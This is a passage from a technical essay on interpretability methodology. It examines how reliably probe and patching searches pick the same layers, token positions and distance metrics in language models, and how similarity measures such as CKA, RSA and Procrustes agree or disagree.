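*The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) shows that finding a nearly best arm can take far fewer samples than finding the best one. If m of n arms are close to the best, a player who tries about n/m arms at random will probably include a good one. In the worked example, 8 of the 32 layers are on the plateau, so n/m is 4. Four random layers include at least one from the plateau 70% of the time, and eight do so 93% of the time.

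Proving that the chosen arm is good still requires trying every arm, because an untried one might be much better. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson compared finding a good arm with proving that it is good, using data from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest in which people had rated 9,061 captions as funny or not. Their algorithm settled on good captions several orders of magnitude sooner than a standard one. The standard algorithm needed several million ratings to certify that a caption's score was within about 0.32 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

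Testing fewer settings saves little computation for probes and distance metrics, because one pass through the model gives the activations at every layer. It saves more for activation patching, which needs a separate run for each layer and position. In both cases, small gaps between settings take many more examples to detect than large ones. A gap of 0.002 is 50 times smaller than a gap of 0.10, so with equal variance it takes 2,500 times as many examples to detect.

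### Why networks produce ties

Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams because each layer adds to what is already there. Suppose every layer adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to everything before it, so that its contribution is entirely new. Ignoring the starting vector, the cosine similarity between the streams after an earlier layer l and a later layer m is √(l/m). This is 0.97 for layers 17 and 18, and 0.85 for layers 16 and 22.

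Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, turn this observation into a measure called effective depth. It is 1 if all L layers hold identical representations and L if the layers are unrelated. If every layer added something entirely new, it would be 2L/(L + 1), which is only 1.94 for a 32-layer model. They measured 16 language models on 10,000 text passages, and 15 had an effective depth 20% to 44% below this value. The sixteenth also fell below it after they corrected for unusually large activations at the first token. They attribute most of the shortfall to layers making similar additions, and warn that it doesn't mean the layers are idle.

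The similarity measure ignores rotations of the activation space, so two layers can count as similar while storing the same information in different directions. A probe trained at layer 18 might do as well as one trained at layer 17, even if the layer-17 probe fails when applied to layer 18.

The additions that real layers make to the residual stream are also small over much of the network. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's addition relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle and stayed low until the last few layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) likewise reports that the first few and final layers change the stream much more than the intermediate ones. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) found that small changes still add up with depth. This accumulation is why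 a plateau covers only a limited range of layers.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which they take as evidence that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. If they are right, a plateau covering the same share of the depth contains more layers in a deeper model, so the exact winner should replicate less often.

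Networks may also store the same information in several places. *BLADE* suggests this as one plausible explanation for why its layer searches chose different layers each time with almost no change in AUROC. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) cites studies that removed attention heads and whole layers with only marginal losses in performance. But the amount of redundancy depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing half the layers had little effect on a general-knowledge benchmark but hurt performance on mathematics.

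Attention creates ties between token positions by copying information from earlier tokens to later ones, but the copying is often incomplete. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect the sentiment of film reviews. A logistic regression probe, averaged over four layers, was 87.4% accurate on the prompt, 83.5% at the fifth generated token and 75.4% at the twentieth.

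Many distance metrics are nearly transformations of one another, so they rank examples in almost the same order and get similar AUROCs. If eight layers, two positions and three metrics all do equally well, there are 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 tied settings. Two searches that are equally likely to pick any of them agree on the exact winner about 2% of the time.

Measured scores fit this explanation. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, probes at the middle, three-quarter and final layers were between 89.7% and 90.0% accurate on the prompt, compared with 75.1% at layer 3. If two of the later-layer probes disagreed on 5% of reviews, it would take about 44,000 reviews to establish a difference of 0.3 percentage points in their accuracy.

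*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found that a probe's balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76 of a 70-billion-parameter model. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used a correlation score to measure how well probes predict a model's errors beyond what its confidence already predicts. The top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in every model tested and by less than 0.001 in some. For GPT-2, the score peaked at layer 8 (0.288) under one protocol and at layer 11 (0.282) under another.

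### When to expect a sharp peak

A probe reads the residual stream, a running total that changes slowly from layer to layer, so probes at nearby layers tend to give similar results. Results can change more abruptly between layers when an experiment isolates one component's contribution. If a single induction head does most of the copying in a model, patching its output should have a large effect, while patching other heads in nearby layers may have very little.

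Csordás and colleagues looked for such dependencies by subtracting one layer's contribution from the input to each later layer and measuring how much the later layer's contribution changed. When they looked only at effects on later tokens, a few pairs of layers stood out, some far apart. They interpret these as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, as induction heads do. A search over pairs like these can have a clear winner within one trained model, but Trott found that a head's location can differ between training runs.

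Some causal searches look for the last layer at which a token still matters. Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's activation with an uninformative average, at each layer in turn. On a basic arithmetic question, the replacement affected the answer until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. This cutoff may therefore be easier to locate than the layer where a probe decodes the token best.

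Peaks can also be sharper near the ends of the network, where each layer changes the residual stream more. The location and sharpness of the peak depend on the property as well as the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes for five properties on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy at telling refusals from wrong answers rose steadily and peaked at the last layer, while accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones peaked in the middle. When the probe had to tell right answers from wrong ones on obscure questions only, the layers within one standard deviation of the best spanned nearly the whole network, and the paper makes no claim about depth from that peak.

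More training data can also make a peak easier to see. Wu and Wei trained truth probes on 100,000 labelled examples and found that the error rose again after the best layer in all seven Qwen2.5 models. The best layer's error was 0.084 lower than the last layer's in the smallest model, but only 0.018 lower in the largest.

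## How stable selected layers and token positions have proved

How often two searches agree depends on how often each setting wins, but most papers report only the winner of a single search. A few researchers have repeated their searches and published how often each setting won, or at least the scores of the runners-up.

### Fifty splits of one coding dataset

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested whether a model's activations before it writes any code predict whether the code will work. The 36-layer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, passed the unit tests on its first attempt for 178 of 444 programming tasks. Di Cicco recorded each task's activations at the last prompt token in layers 29 to 36 and trained logistic regression probes on them to predict a pass.

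Di Cicco split the tasks at random 50 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. In each split, Di Cicco used cross-validation within the training portion to choose among eight layers and five regularisation strengths, then scored the chosen probe once on the test tasks. The average test AUROC was 0.881. The last column of this table comes from a separate sweep that scored each layer on its own.

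| Layer | Splits won, of 50 | Cross-validated AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 13 | 0.877 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.878 |
| 31 | 4 | 0.876 |
| 32 | 3 | 0.876 |
| 33 | 8 | 0.877 |
| 34 | 2 | 0.875 |
| 35 | 2 | 0.873 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.873 |

Layer 30 was selected most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits. The same layer was selected in both splits for 238 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or 19%. If eight layers were equally good, the selections would match 12.5% of the time, so the search only mildly favored some layers over others. That is unsurprising when the best and worst layers differ by 0.005.

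A family of nearby layers replicates better than the exact winner. Layers 29 to 33 won 44 of the 50 splits, and in 77% of pairs of splits, both winners were in that range. But the range was chosen after looking at these counts, so it would need a test on new data before anyone could claim it is stable.

Even the 19% is probably too high an estimate for fresh tasks, because any two training portions share about 80% of their contents.

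The result also depends on which layers were searched. Di Cicco recorded only the upper layers because earlier work had found that properties become easier to separate linearly with depth. The winner on every split therefore had to be an upper layer, so the experiment can't show that upper layers are best. The second most frequent winner was layer 29, the lowest one recorded, so the plateau may well continue below it. Layer 29 is 81% of the way through the network, deeper than the best layer for any of Wu and Wei's truth probes. Those probes predicted a different property in older models, but the comparison is still a reason to test the layers Di Cicco left out.

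### Ten searches for a set of four layers

*BLADE* searches for four layers instead of one. It first trains a large probe on all the layers together to predict whether the model has reasoned enough to answer correctly. It then freezes that probe and gives each layer an adjustable weight. Only the four layers with the highest weights feed a smaller probe, which learns from the correct labels and the large probe's outputs. Training adjusts the weights until the search settles on four layers.

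Ten runs on Qwen3-8B produced ten sets of four layers, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.119 between pairs. Two sets that share one layer have an overlap of 1/7, or 0.143, so the average pair shared less than one layer. Sets drawn at random from the model's 36 layers would have an average overlap of 0.066, with a standard error of about 0.014 across 45 pairs, so the runs agreed only slightly more than random draws would. The correlation between their full layer rankings was −0.002. Yet the AUROC was 0.871 ± 0.004. Qwen3-4B gave nearly the same results, with an overlap of 0.133 and an AUROC of 0.866 ± 0.003.

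All this instability arose on one fixed data split, before any new data could add to it.

*BLADE* makes its final selection by taking the four layers that the ten runs selected most often. Counting from zero, these were layers 15, 19, 31 and 35 in the larger model and 19, 21, 22 and 27 in the smaller one. The larger model's layers range from just before the middle of the network to its last layer, so no contiguous band describes them well. The researchers combined only one batch of ten runs per model, so it is unclear whether another ten would produce the same four layers.

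They also compared the chosen sets with simpler alternatives, using a score that rewards shorter reasoning and penalises lost accuracy. The score is the fraction of tokens saved, plus three times any relative gain in accuracy or minus five times any relative loss. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Layers the probe reads | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Four chosen by the search | 0.213 | 0.175 |
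| Four fixed layers from an earlier method | 0.199 | 0.169 |
| Four random layers, average of ten draws | 0.166 | 0.151 |
| Four adjacent middle layers | 0.159 | 0.176 |
| Four evenly spaced layers | 0.151 | 0.176 |
| All layers | 0.103 | 0.147 |
| Best single layer | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Worst single layer | −0.162 | 0.024 |

In the smaller model, the layers found by search did no better than two sets that could have been chosen in advance. In the larger model, they beat both sets, but the band of adjacent middle layers did slightly worse than random layers. A claim that "the middle layers" carry the signal would therefore have support from only one of the two models. The number of layers had a more consistent effect than their location, since every way of choosing four layers beat the best single layer in both models.

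### Near-ties, and searches with nothing to find

Most studies don't count how often each layer wins, but the gap between the winner and the runners-up gives some idea of how stable the winner is. Carmichael swept all the layers with one random seed to make a shortlist, then used seven other seeds to choose from it. The top three layers nearly tied in every model. In Qwen2.5-14B, their correlation scores differed by 0.0005, while the standard deviation across seeds at the winning layer was 0.032, more than sixty times as large. A lead that small could reflect the choice of seeds as easily as a difference between layers.

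The score at the chosen layer was more stable than the choice of layer. On a separate test split with new probe seeds, the score changed by an average of 4.3% across 12 models. The largest change was in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it fell from 0.275 to 0.236.

The relative depth of the winning layer was fairly consistent within one model family but not across families. In six Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, the winning layer was between 61% and 79% of the way through the model. The shortlist mostly excluded layers beyond 80%, so the upper limit is partly due to the method. In two Gemma 3 models, the winning layers were at 42% and 18%. Someone who had studied only Qwen might have searched only the second half of Gemma's layers and missed both.

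A search always returns a winning layer, even when no layer stands out. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the winners were layers 0 and 1, but no layer scored above 0.12. Carmichael considers scores up to 0.15 too close to those of random or undertrained probes to be a usable signal, and describes these winners as the highest points of a flat profile. On test data from the 3B model, the winning first layer scored 0.088, lower than the last layer's 0.104. A paper that reported only "layer 0" would therefore suggest a specific location for a signal that is barely present.

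Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, report both a peak layer and a range of high-scoring layers. They looked for an internal state that a model reuses for several later operations, such as querying, comparing or updating the same information. Their score measures how much assuming one shared state shortens a statistical description of the model's responses, compared with the best alternative. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the score began to rise around layers 10 to 12, stayed high from about layer 16 to layer 23 and peaked around layer 19.

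Ma and colleagues chose layer 19 on validation data and fixed it before testing. They interpret it as marking a stage of processing and say that other models may reach that stage at a different depth. But their curve, which has a plateau of layers that score well, is an average over seeds, and they point out that a stable average can hide seeds that peak at quite different layers. The plateau therefore doesn't show how often a new search would choose one of its layers.

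### New datasets and new kinds of conversation

The evidence so far mostly comes from repeating a search on similar data. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes trained on one kind of unanswerable question work on other kinds. Some of their datasets contain mathematics problems with a missing quantity, some contain passages that lack the answer, and some contain questions to which nobody knows the answer. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had average AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.98 in each of six models.

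To compare datasets, Kamiński and colleagues chose one common layer per model, the one with the highest average AUROC within the datasets. When they expanded from four datasets to six, the selected layer changed in three of the six models. It moved from 32 to 31 in Gemma 4 12B, from 26 to 31 in Granite 4.1 8B and from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B.

A move of nine layers could matter a great deal here, even if both layers were on the same plateau, because a layer that works well within each dataset doesn't necessarily work well for transfer between them. At the original common layers, probes transferred between the mathematics datasets and SQuAD 2.0, one of the passage datasets, had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.94. At the new common layers, the range was 0.38 to 0.94, so some probes now ranked examples worse than chance.

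The choice of layer also affected the study's main conclusion. Kamiński and colleagues decided in advance to call two kinds of unanswerability dissociated if average transfer was at most 0.65 or fell at least 0.20 below performance within a dataset. Four of the six models met this criterion with the common layer from four datasets, and all six met it when the layer was chosen separately for each training dataset.

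Plateaus were also narrower for transfer. In one test, the researchers trained a probe on all but one kind of unanswerability and tested it on the one left out. In the four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, only one to four layers came within 0.02 of the best AUROC. A family of 11 layers, like the toy model's middle layers, would then include at least seven that scored more than 0.02 below the best. The researchers chose the best layer using the held-out data's own labels, so they treat the peak scores as upper bounds.

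The hardest test used conversations in which the user reveals a task one piece at a time, and the probe had to classify whether the user had given enough information for an answer. Probes trained on single questions did best on those questions in the middle and later layers. In three of the four models tested, those layers gave AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.55 on the conversations. The best results on the conversations, between 0.77 and 0.85, came from the first one or two layers, where Kamiński and colleagues attribute the signal partly to surface features of the text.

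Yet new probes trained on the conversations gave an AUROC between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer after the initial embedding. The later layers still contained useful information, but the weights learned from single questions no longer fitted it. A failure to transfer at layer 30 can therefore be a failure of the trained probe rather than of the layer. The similar scores across layers don't reveal much about the model's internal reasoning, because a simple classifier based on the words in the user's turns did about as well as the new probes.

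### Models trained in different ways

Changing the model can also change which layer is best, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that each chat model tested had the same best layer as the base model from which developers had trained it. The best layer was the one at which probes for true and false statements transferred best between kinds of truth, such as facts, logic and fiction. The models tested included Llama and Qwen models of several sizes.

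This is the strongest case here for the exact layer staying the same when the model changes, though the two versions of each model are very closely related. An exact match is also more likely when fewer layers are recorded. To save computation, Ying and colleagues recorded only every fifth layer of the 70-billion-parameter models and every second layer of the 14-billion-parameter ones, so a shift of two or three layers in the largest models could have gone unnoticed. They recorded every layer in the smaller models.

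In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that such stability is general. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have an unusual behaviour so that they can test whether interpretability methods detect it. The team trained 61 from two small base models and gave each organism one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often.

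Models that behaved alike were not equally easy to interpret. One method tested was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How easily an oracle could identify a model's quirk depended on how the quirk had been trained, but the ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another and sometimes between the two base models. When the researchers used these models' outputs to teach the quirks to new models, the oracles' average accuracy fell from 41.1% to 16.3%.

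Both broad and narrow claims failed to replicate. An earlier study had found that mixing unrelated examples into the training data reliably made quirks harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues tested this in eight comparisons, using activation oracles on one base model. Mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two comparisons, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four.

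Retraining on the same data in a different order changed little. A team that tested robustness only by reshuffling would have concluded that its results were stable, although a different training method could have overturned them. The reshuffling experiment covered only the cake-baking quirk, which was hard to detect in any case.

The main results report only each model's best score from two or three layers. This is a reasonable way to compare models whose best layers may differ, but it doesn't show whether they do. The error bars are for the highest-scoring layer and don't account for how it was selected. Anyone using a fixed layer as a detector would need separate scores for each layer and training method.

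### Token positions

Token positions are harder to match from one search to another than layers are. A 32-layer model has a layer 18 every time it runs, but the fortieth token of one answer has no particular connection with the fortieth token of another. Researchers therefore name positions by their role, such as the last token of the prompt. They also tend to compare only a few positions, once, and keep the best. None of the studies in this section repeated a search over positions on resampled data and counted how often each position won, as Di Cicco did for layers.

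Token position can matter more than the exact layer. In the film-review experiment in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, moving a probe from the prompt to the twentieth generated token lowered its accuracy by 12 percentage points, a far larger effect than any choice among the later layers had.

The best-known case for a particular position comes from Orgad and colleagues' *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), which found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated in the tokens that state the answer. In "The capital of France is Paris, as most people know", that means reading from "Paris" instead of from the end of the sentence. Probes that read from these exact-answer tokens detected errors better. Using this position gives the researcher another choice to make, which is how to find the answer in the text. As Kamiński and colleagues note, the same study found that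 its error detectors didn't transfer universally across ten tasks. But a detector can fail on a new task because its weights no longer fit, even if the answer tokens are still the best place to read from.

Earlier truthfulness probes were trained on different token positions. Ying and colleagues list two methods that trained on the last token and one that trained on all tokens separately. They compared both options with averaging the activations over all the tokens of the statement. Averaging performed best, and they used it for the rest of the study.

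That comparison gave averaging two advantages. Ying and colleagues first ranked the layers using averaged activations and compared the three options only on the top five, so a layer where the last token worked especially well might have been left out. They also tested every probe on averaged activations, even probes trained on single tokens, because earlier studies had found that this performed best. A probe trained on the last token was therefore tested on a kind of input it had not been trained on. Their result supports averaging as a practical choice for their detector, but it is weak evidence that the last token contains less information.

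They made this comparison on Llama-3.3-70B, then kept averaging for all the other models and searched again only over layers. The study's evidence that a choice carries over between models is therefore about layers, not positions.

Other studies fixed the position before they began. Di Cicco recorded only the last prompt token. Kamiński and colleagues also stored an average over tokens but used the last prompt token throughout. Their new probes for conversations show that this position is still informative in a very different kind of text, but don't establish that it is still the best one. Ma and colleagues searched over positions and layers together. Their score was low early in the prompt, highest at a middle position and lower again near the output, where they think the model is preparing for one specific operation. They report this as a single map for the selected model, without counting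 how often each position scored highest.

*BLADE* comes closest to testing whether a choice of positions holds on new datasets. Its probe decides whether to stop the model's reasoning, and it can run only at expressions of self-doubt, such as "wait", or also at the ends of ordinary sentences. Including the sentence ends raised the average score over five benchmarks, on the same measure of saved tokens and accuracy as before, from 0.187 to 0.213 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.112 to 0.175 for Qwen3-4B.

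The advantage was less consistent on individual benchmarks. The larger set scores higher in seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark when the score's formula is applied to the published accuracies and token counts. Self-doubt positions alone did better on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, for both models, and on the 2023 AMC, an easier one, for Qwen3-8B. These figures use whichever of four stopping thresholds gave the best score on each benchmark, so they are optimistic for both options. The options also differ in their stopping rules as well as their positions, because one positive prediction at an expression of self-doubt stops the reasoning, whereas sentence endings require two in a row.

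## What the choice of distance metric changes

The toy team's grid also includes five distance metrics. A team can compare layers and token positions only by experiment, but it can use the metrics' formulas to work out which metrics must agree and which can disagree.

### Distances between two activations

Cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v), ignores the lengths of the activation vectors u and v, while Euclidean distance, |u − v|, depends on them. The choice of metric can therefore change which of two vectors is closer to a third. Take u = (1, 0), v = (3, 0) and w = (0.8, 0.6). The cosine distance from u is 0 for v and 0.2 for w, so v is closer. The Euclidean distance from u is 2 for v and 0.63 for w, so w is closer.

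If every vector has length 1, the disagreement disappears. Expanding the square gives:

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

When the vectors being compared have length 1, squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two metrics rank all pairs identically. They also give the same ranking of vectors u by distance from a fixed average m, even if m's length isn't 1, because |u − m|² = 1 + |m|² − 2|m| cos(u, m), and only the cosine varies with u.

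AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples. If the toy team rescales its activations to length 1 before doing anything else, cosine and Euclidean distance will produce the same ranking and tie at every layer and position, leaving at most 512 distinct settings out of 640. Whether the team reports cosine or Euclidean as the winner may then depend only on which the code ran first.

Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after whitening, a linear transformation that removes correlations between components and gives the data equal variance in every direction. Whitening multiplies each vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix, so the squared distance between two whitened vectors is |Σ^(−1/2)(u − v)|² = (u − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − v), the squared Mahalanobis distance. Whitening can change how points rank by distance. If the data has a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another,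 a point 10 units from the average along the first axis is one standard deviation away, while a point 3 units away along the second is three standard deviations away. The first point is therefore farther from the average by Euclidean distance but closer by Mahalanobis distance.

Whitening also needs more data than the toy team has. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 right answers has a rank of at most 499, so with 4,096 components it has no inverse. The team would have to regularise it, for example by adding a small constant to the diagonal, and the size of that constant is one more choice in the search grid.

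### Comparing whole layers

Researchers also ask whether two layers, or two models, arrange the same inputs similarly. They can't compare coordinates directly, because component 7 of one model has no counterpart in another. The matrices X and Y hold the first and second representations, with one row per input and one column per component, after subtracting each column's mean.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of inputs in X, does the same in Y, and correlates the two lists, usually by rank:

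RSA = rank correlation between d(xᵢ, xⱼ) and d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of inputs

Suppose the three pairs formed by three inputs have distances of 1, 4 and 5 in X, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 in Y. The ranks are 1, 2, 3 in X and 1, 3, 2 in Y, so the rank correlation is 0.5. RSA doesn't specify which distance d to use.

*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) does fix its comparison:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

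Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

*Procrustes distance* comes from rotating or reflecting one cloud of points until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measuring the mismatch that remains:

min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …)

The sᵢ are the singular values of XᵀY, which measure the strengths of the patterns the two representations share. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA depends on the sum of their squares and Procrustes on their plain sum. If one shared pattern has strength 10 and five others have strength 1, the strong one contributes 100 of 105 (95%) to CKA's numerator but only 10 of 15 (67%) to the Procrustes sum. Differences in the weaker patterns can therefore have little effect on CKA. The same paper proves that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity,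 so the two can't differ much when CKA is close to 1.

Some measures are duplicates under different names, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note that linear CKA is the same as an older statistic, the RV coefficient, and that the unnormalised Bures distance equals the Procrustes distance. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) cites work showing that a centred version of RSA is equivalent to CKA.

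### Grouping metrics by what they ignore

Every measure stays the same under some changes to the data. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of transformations that researchers often want to leave a measure unchanged: reordering the components, rotating or reflecting the space, rescaling everything by one factor, shifting everything by one vector, applying any invertible linear map, and combining such a map with a shift. The table shows whether the ranking of the toy team's distances stays the same under four of these.

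| Distance | Rotation | One common rescaling | One common shift | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Euclidean | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Mahalanobis, with Σ estimated again | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Manhattan | Can change | Same | Same | Can change |
| Correlation | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |

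This suggests three families of metrics. Cosine and Euclidean distance don't depend on the choice of axes but do depend on how much the data varies in each direction. Mahalanobis distance depends on neither. Manhattan and correlation distance depend on the axes, because they treat the individual components as meaningful. The team can write this grouping down before it sees any scores, which it can't do with a family such as "the three metrics that did best". The algebra guarantees that members of a family are unaffected by similar changes to the data, but they may still score differently on real data.

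Researchers disagree about how much a measure should ignore. One argument for ignoring every invertible linear map, which Klabunde and colleagues describe, is that the next linear layer could undo the map without changing the network's behaviour. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most highly correlated combinations of components in two representations, ignores these maps. The main objection is that CCA treats all full-rank representations as equivalent when they have more components than there are inputs.

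The two positions are ends of a continuous scale. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) partially whiten the data before rotating it, using a parameter α that runs from 0 (full whitening) to 1 (none). At α = 1, rotations don't change their measure, as with Procrustes. At α = 0, no linear map changes it, and it is closely related to CCA. A study could search over α as it searches over layers, and neighbouring values would probably give similar scores.

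A measure can also be insensitive to something the researcher cares about. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) split one representation's components into random halves, computed cosine distances within each half, and correlated the two sets of distances. Rotating a representation onto its principal axes reduced this correlation from 0.903 to nearly zero, while linear CKA between the original and rotated versions was 1.000. The two versions are identical by CKA, but a probe that reads only some of the components could perform very differently on them.

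Raju found that, across 2,463 configurations, CKA and split-half agreement correlated at +0.75 under most transformations, but at −0.47 when the transformation compressed the data to its leading principal components. A correlation between two metrics on one collection of data therefore doesn't show that they are interchangeable on another.

### When similarity measures disagree

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, worried that the variety of measures gave researchers too many degrees of freedom. They tested the measures on BERT, an early transformer language model, by deleting the principal components of its last layer, smallest first, until each measure registered a larger change than retraining with a new random seed would cause. CKA passed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when a sentiment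 probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%. Procrustes passed it at about 85%, with accuracy down to 70%. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the more important correlations, passed it at only about 55%, with accuracy still at 75%.

PWCCA, by contrast, was too sensitive to the random seed. It placed layer 7 of one model farther from layer 7 of the same model trained with a different seed than from any other layer in the original model.

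Ding and colleagues then checked how well each measure's distances predicted differences in what the models could do. These are rank correlations for four of their language tests:

| What varied | Ability compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe accuracy | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe accuracy | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
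| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on unfamiliar sentence types | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA or PWCCA came first in each row, but Procrustes had the highest average over all the language tests. No measure was very useful in the last row.

A different criterion favours a different measure. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well measures separate families of vision models, using 35 models from six families. Their score, d-prime, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between them, divided by the typical standard deviation. RSA scored 3.95, a method that matches individual units between models scored 3.59, Procrustes 3.03, and an unrestricted linear fit 2.02. Two other separation scores gave the same order. But Wu and colleagues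 acknowledge that they assumed families ought to separate. If two families have learned similar representations, a measure that correctly shows them as similar gets a lower score.

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, tests them both against differences in models' predictions and against groups that researchers built to be similar. Neither test directly measures how similar two representations really are.

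The choice of measure can also change the answer to a substantive question. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that more capable models converge on a shared representation, even when one learns from text and another from images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this on 204 pairs of language and vision models with 1,024 captioned images. Without correction, several similarity measures rose with the language model's capability. After they corrected for chance similarity, the correlation with capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure that counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global structure.

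*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, whereas CKA is global and uses numerical values. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the inputs by the shortest possible network, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts how many links the two models' trees share. Across the same 204 pairs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour measure's and also tended to rise with model size.

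You and colleagues next required the models to agree on distances too. Each shared neighbour or link counted for exp(−|difference in log distance| / τ), so a smaller τ is stricter. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, the neighbour measure kept only 5.8% of its original score and the tree measure 5.5%. As they say, some drop is inevitable with such a formula, but the rise with model size also weakened at both scales. On this evidence, models converge on which inputs are related, but much less on exact distances. The result depends on which of these a measure tests, rather than on whether the measure is local or global.

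### Vowels as an outside reference

The tests so far lack a correct answer from outside the models. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, found one in the acoustics of vowels. Phoneticians plot each vowel by its first two formants, the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which reflect how high and how far back the tongue is. Standard software measures formants from a recording without using the models under study, so the distances between vowels are known in advance.

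Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations using recordings in 15 languages, each with between 5 and 28 vowel categories. The representations came from eight pretrained speech and audio models, four neural audio compressors, three sets of conventional spectral features, the raw formant measurements, nine untrained networks and one image model run at two frame rates. For each representation, they averaged all instances of a vowel into one vector, then used RSA to compare the distances between these vectors with the acoustic distances between the vowels.

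The median score was 0.900 for the pretrained models, 0.854 for the spectral features and 0.502 for the untrained networks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gap of about 0.047 between the pretrained models and the spectral features is 9.4% of the distance from an untrained network to a perfect match. The equivalent gap was 8.7% for linear CKA and 6.7% for Procrustes, so pretraining helps by roughly the same amount on all three measures.

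They also ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, but agreed less on the 16 that remain without the untrained networks and the image model:

| Measures compared | All 27 | The 16 trained and spectral representations | The same 16, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.635 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.944 | 0.779 | 0.785 |

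Any reasonable measure can distinguish a trained speech model from an untrained one, and including these easy cases raises the correlation between measures. The measures diverge when ranking models that score similarly, just as repeated layer searches find the same plateau of high-scoring layers but different best layers within it.

Changing the distance metric within a similarity measure can matter as much as changing the measure. Khaous and Wisniewski tested whether RSA and CKA respond differently to the number of vowels, using five combinations of vowel range and dimensionality. Switching RSA from Euclidean to cosine distance changed whether the difference was statistically significant in four of the five. Two differences became significant and two stopped being significant. CKA's results did not change, because its formula has no distance metric to choose. Since the two distances agree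 on vectors of equal length, the reversals must come from variation in the lengths of the representations' vectors.

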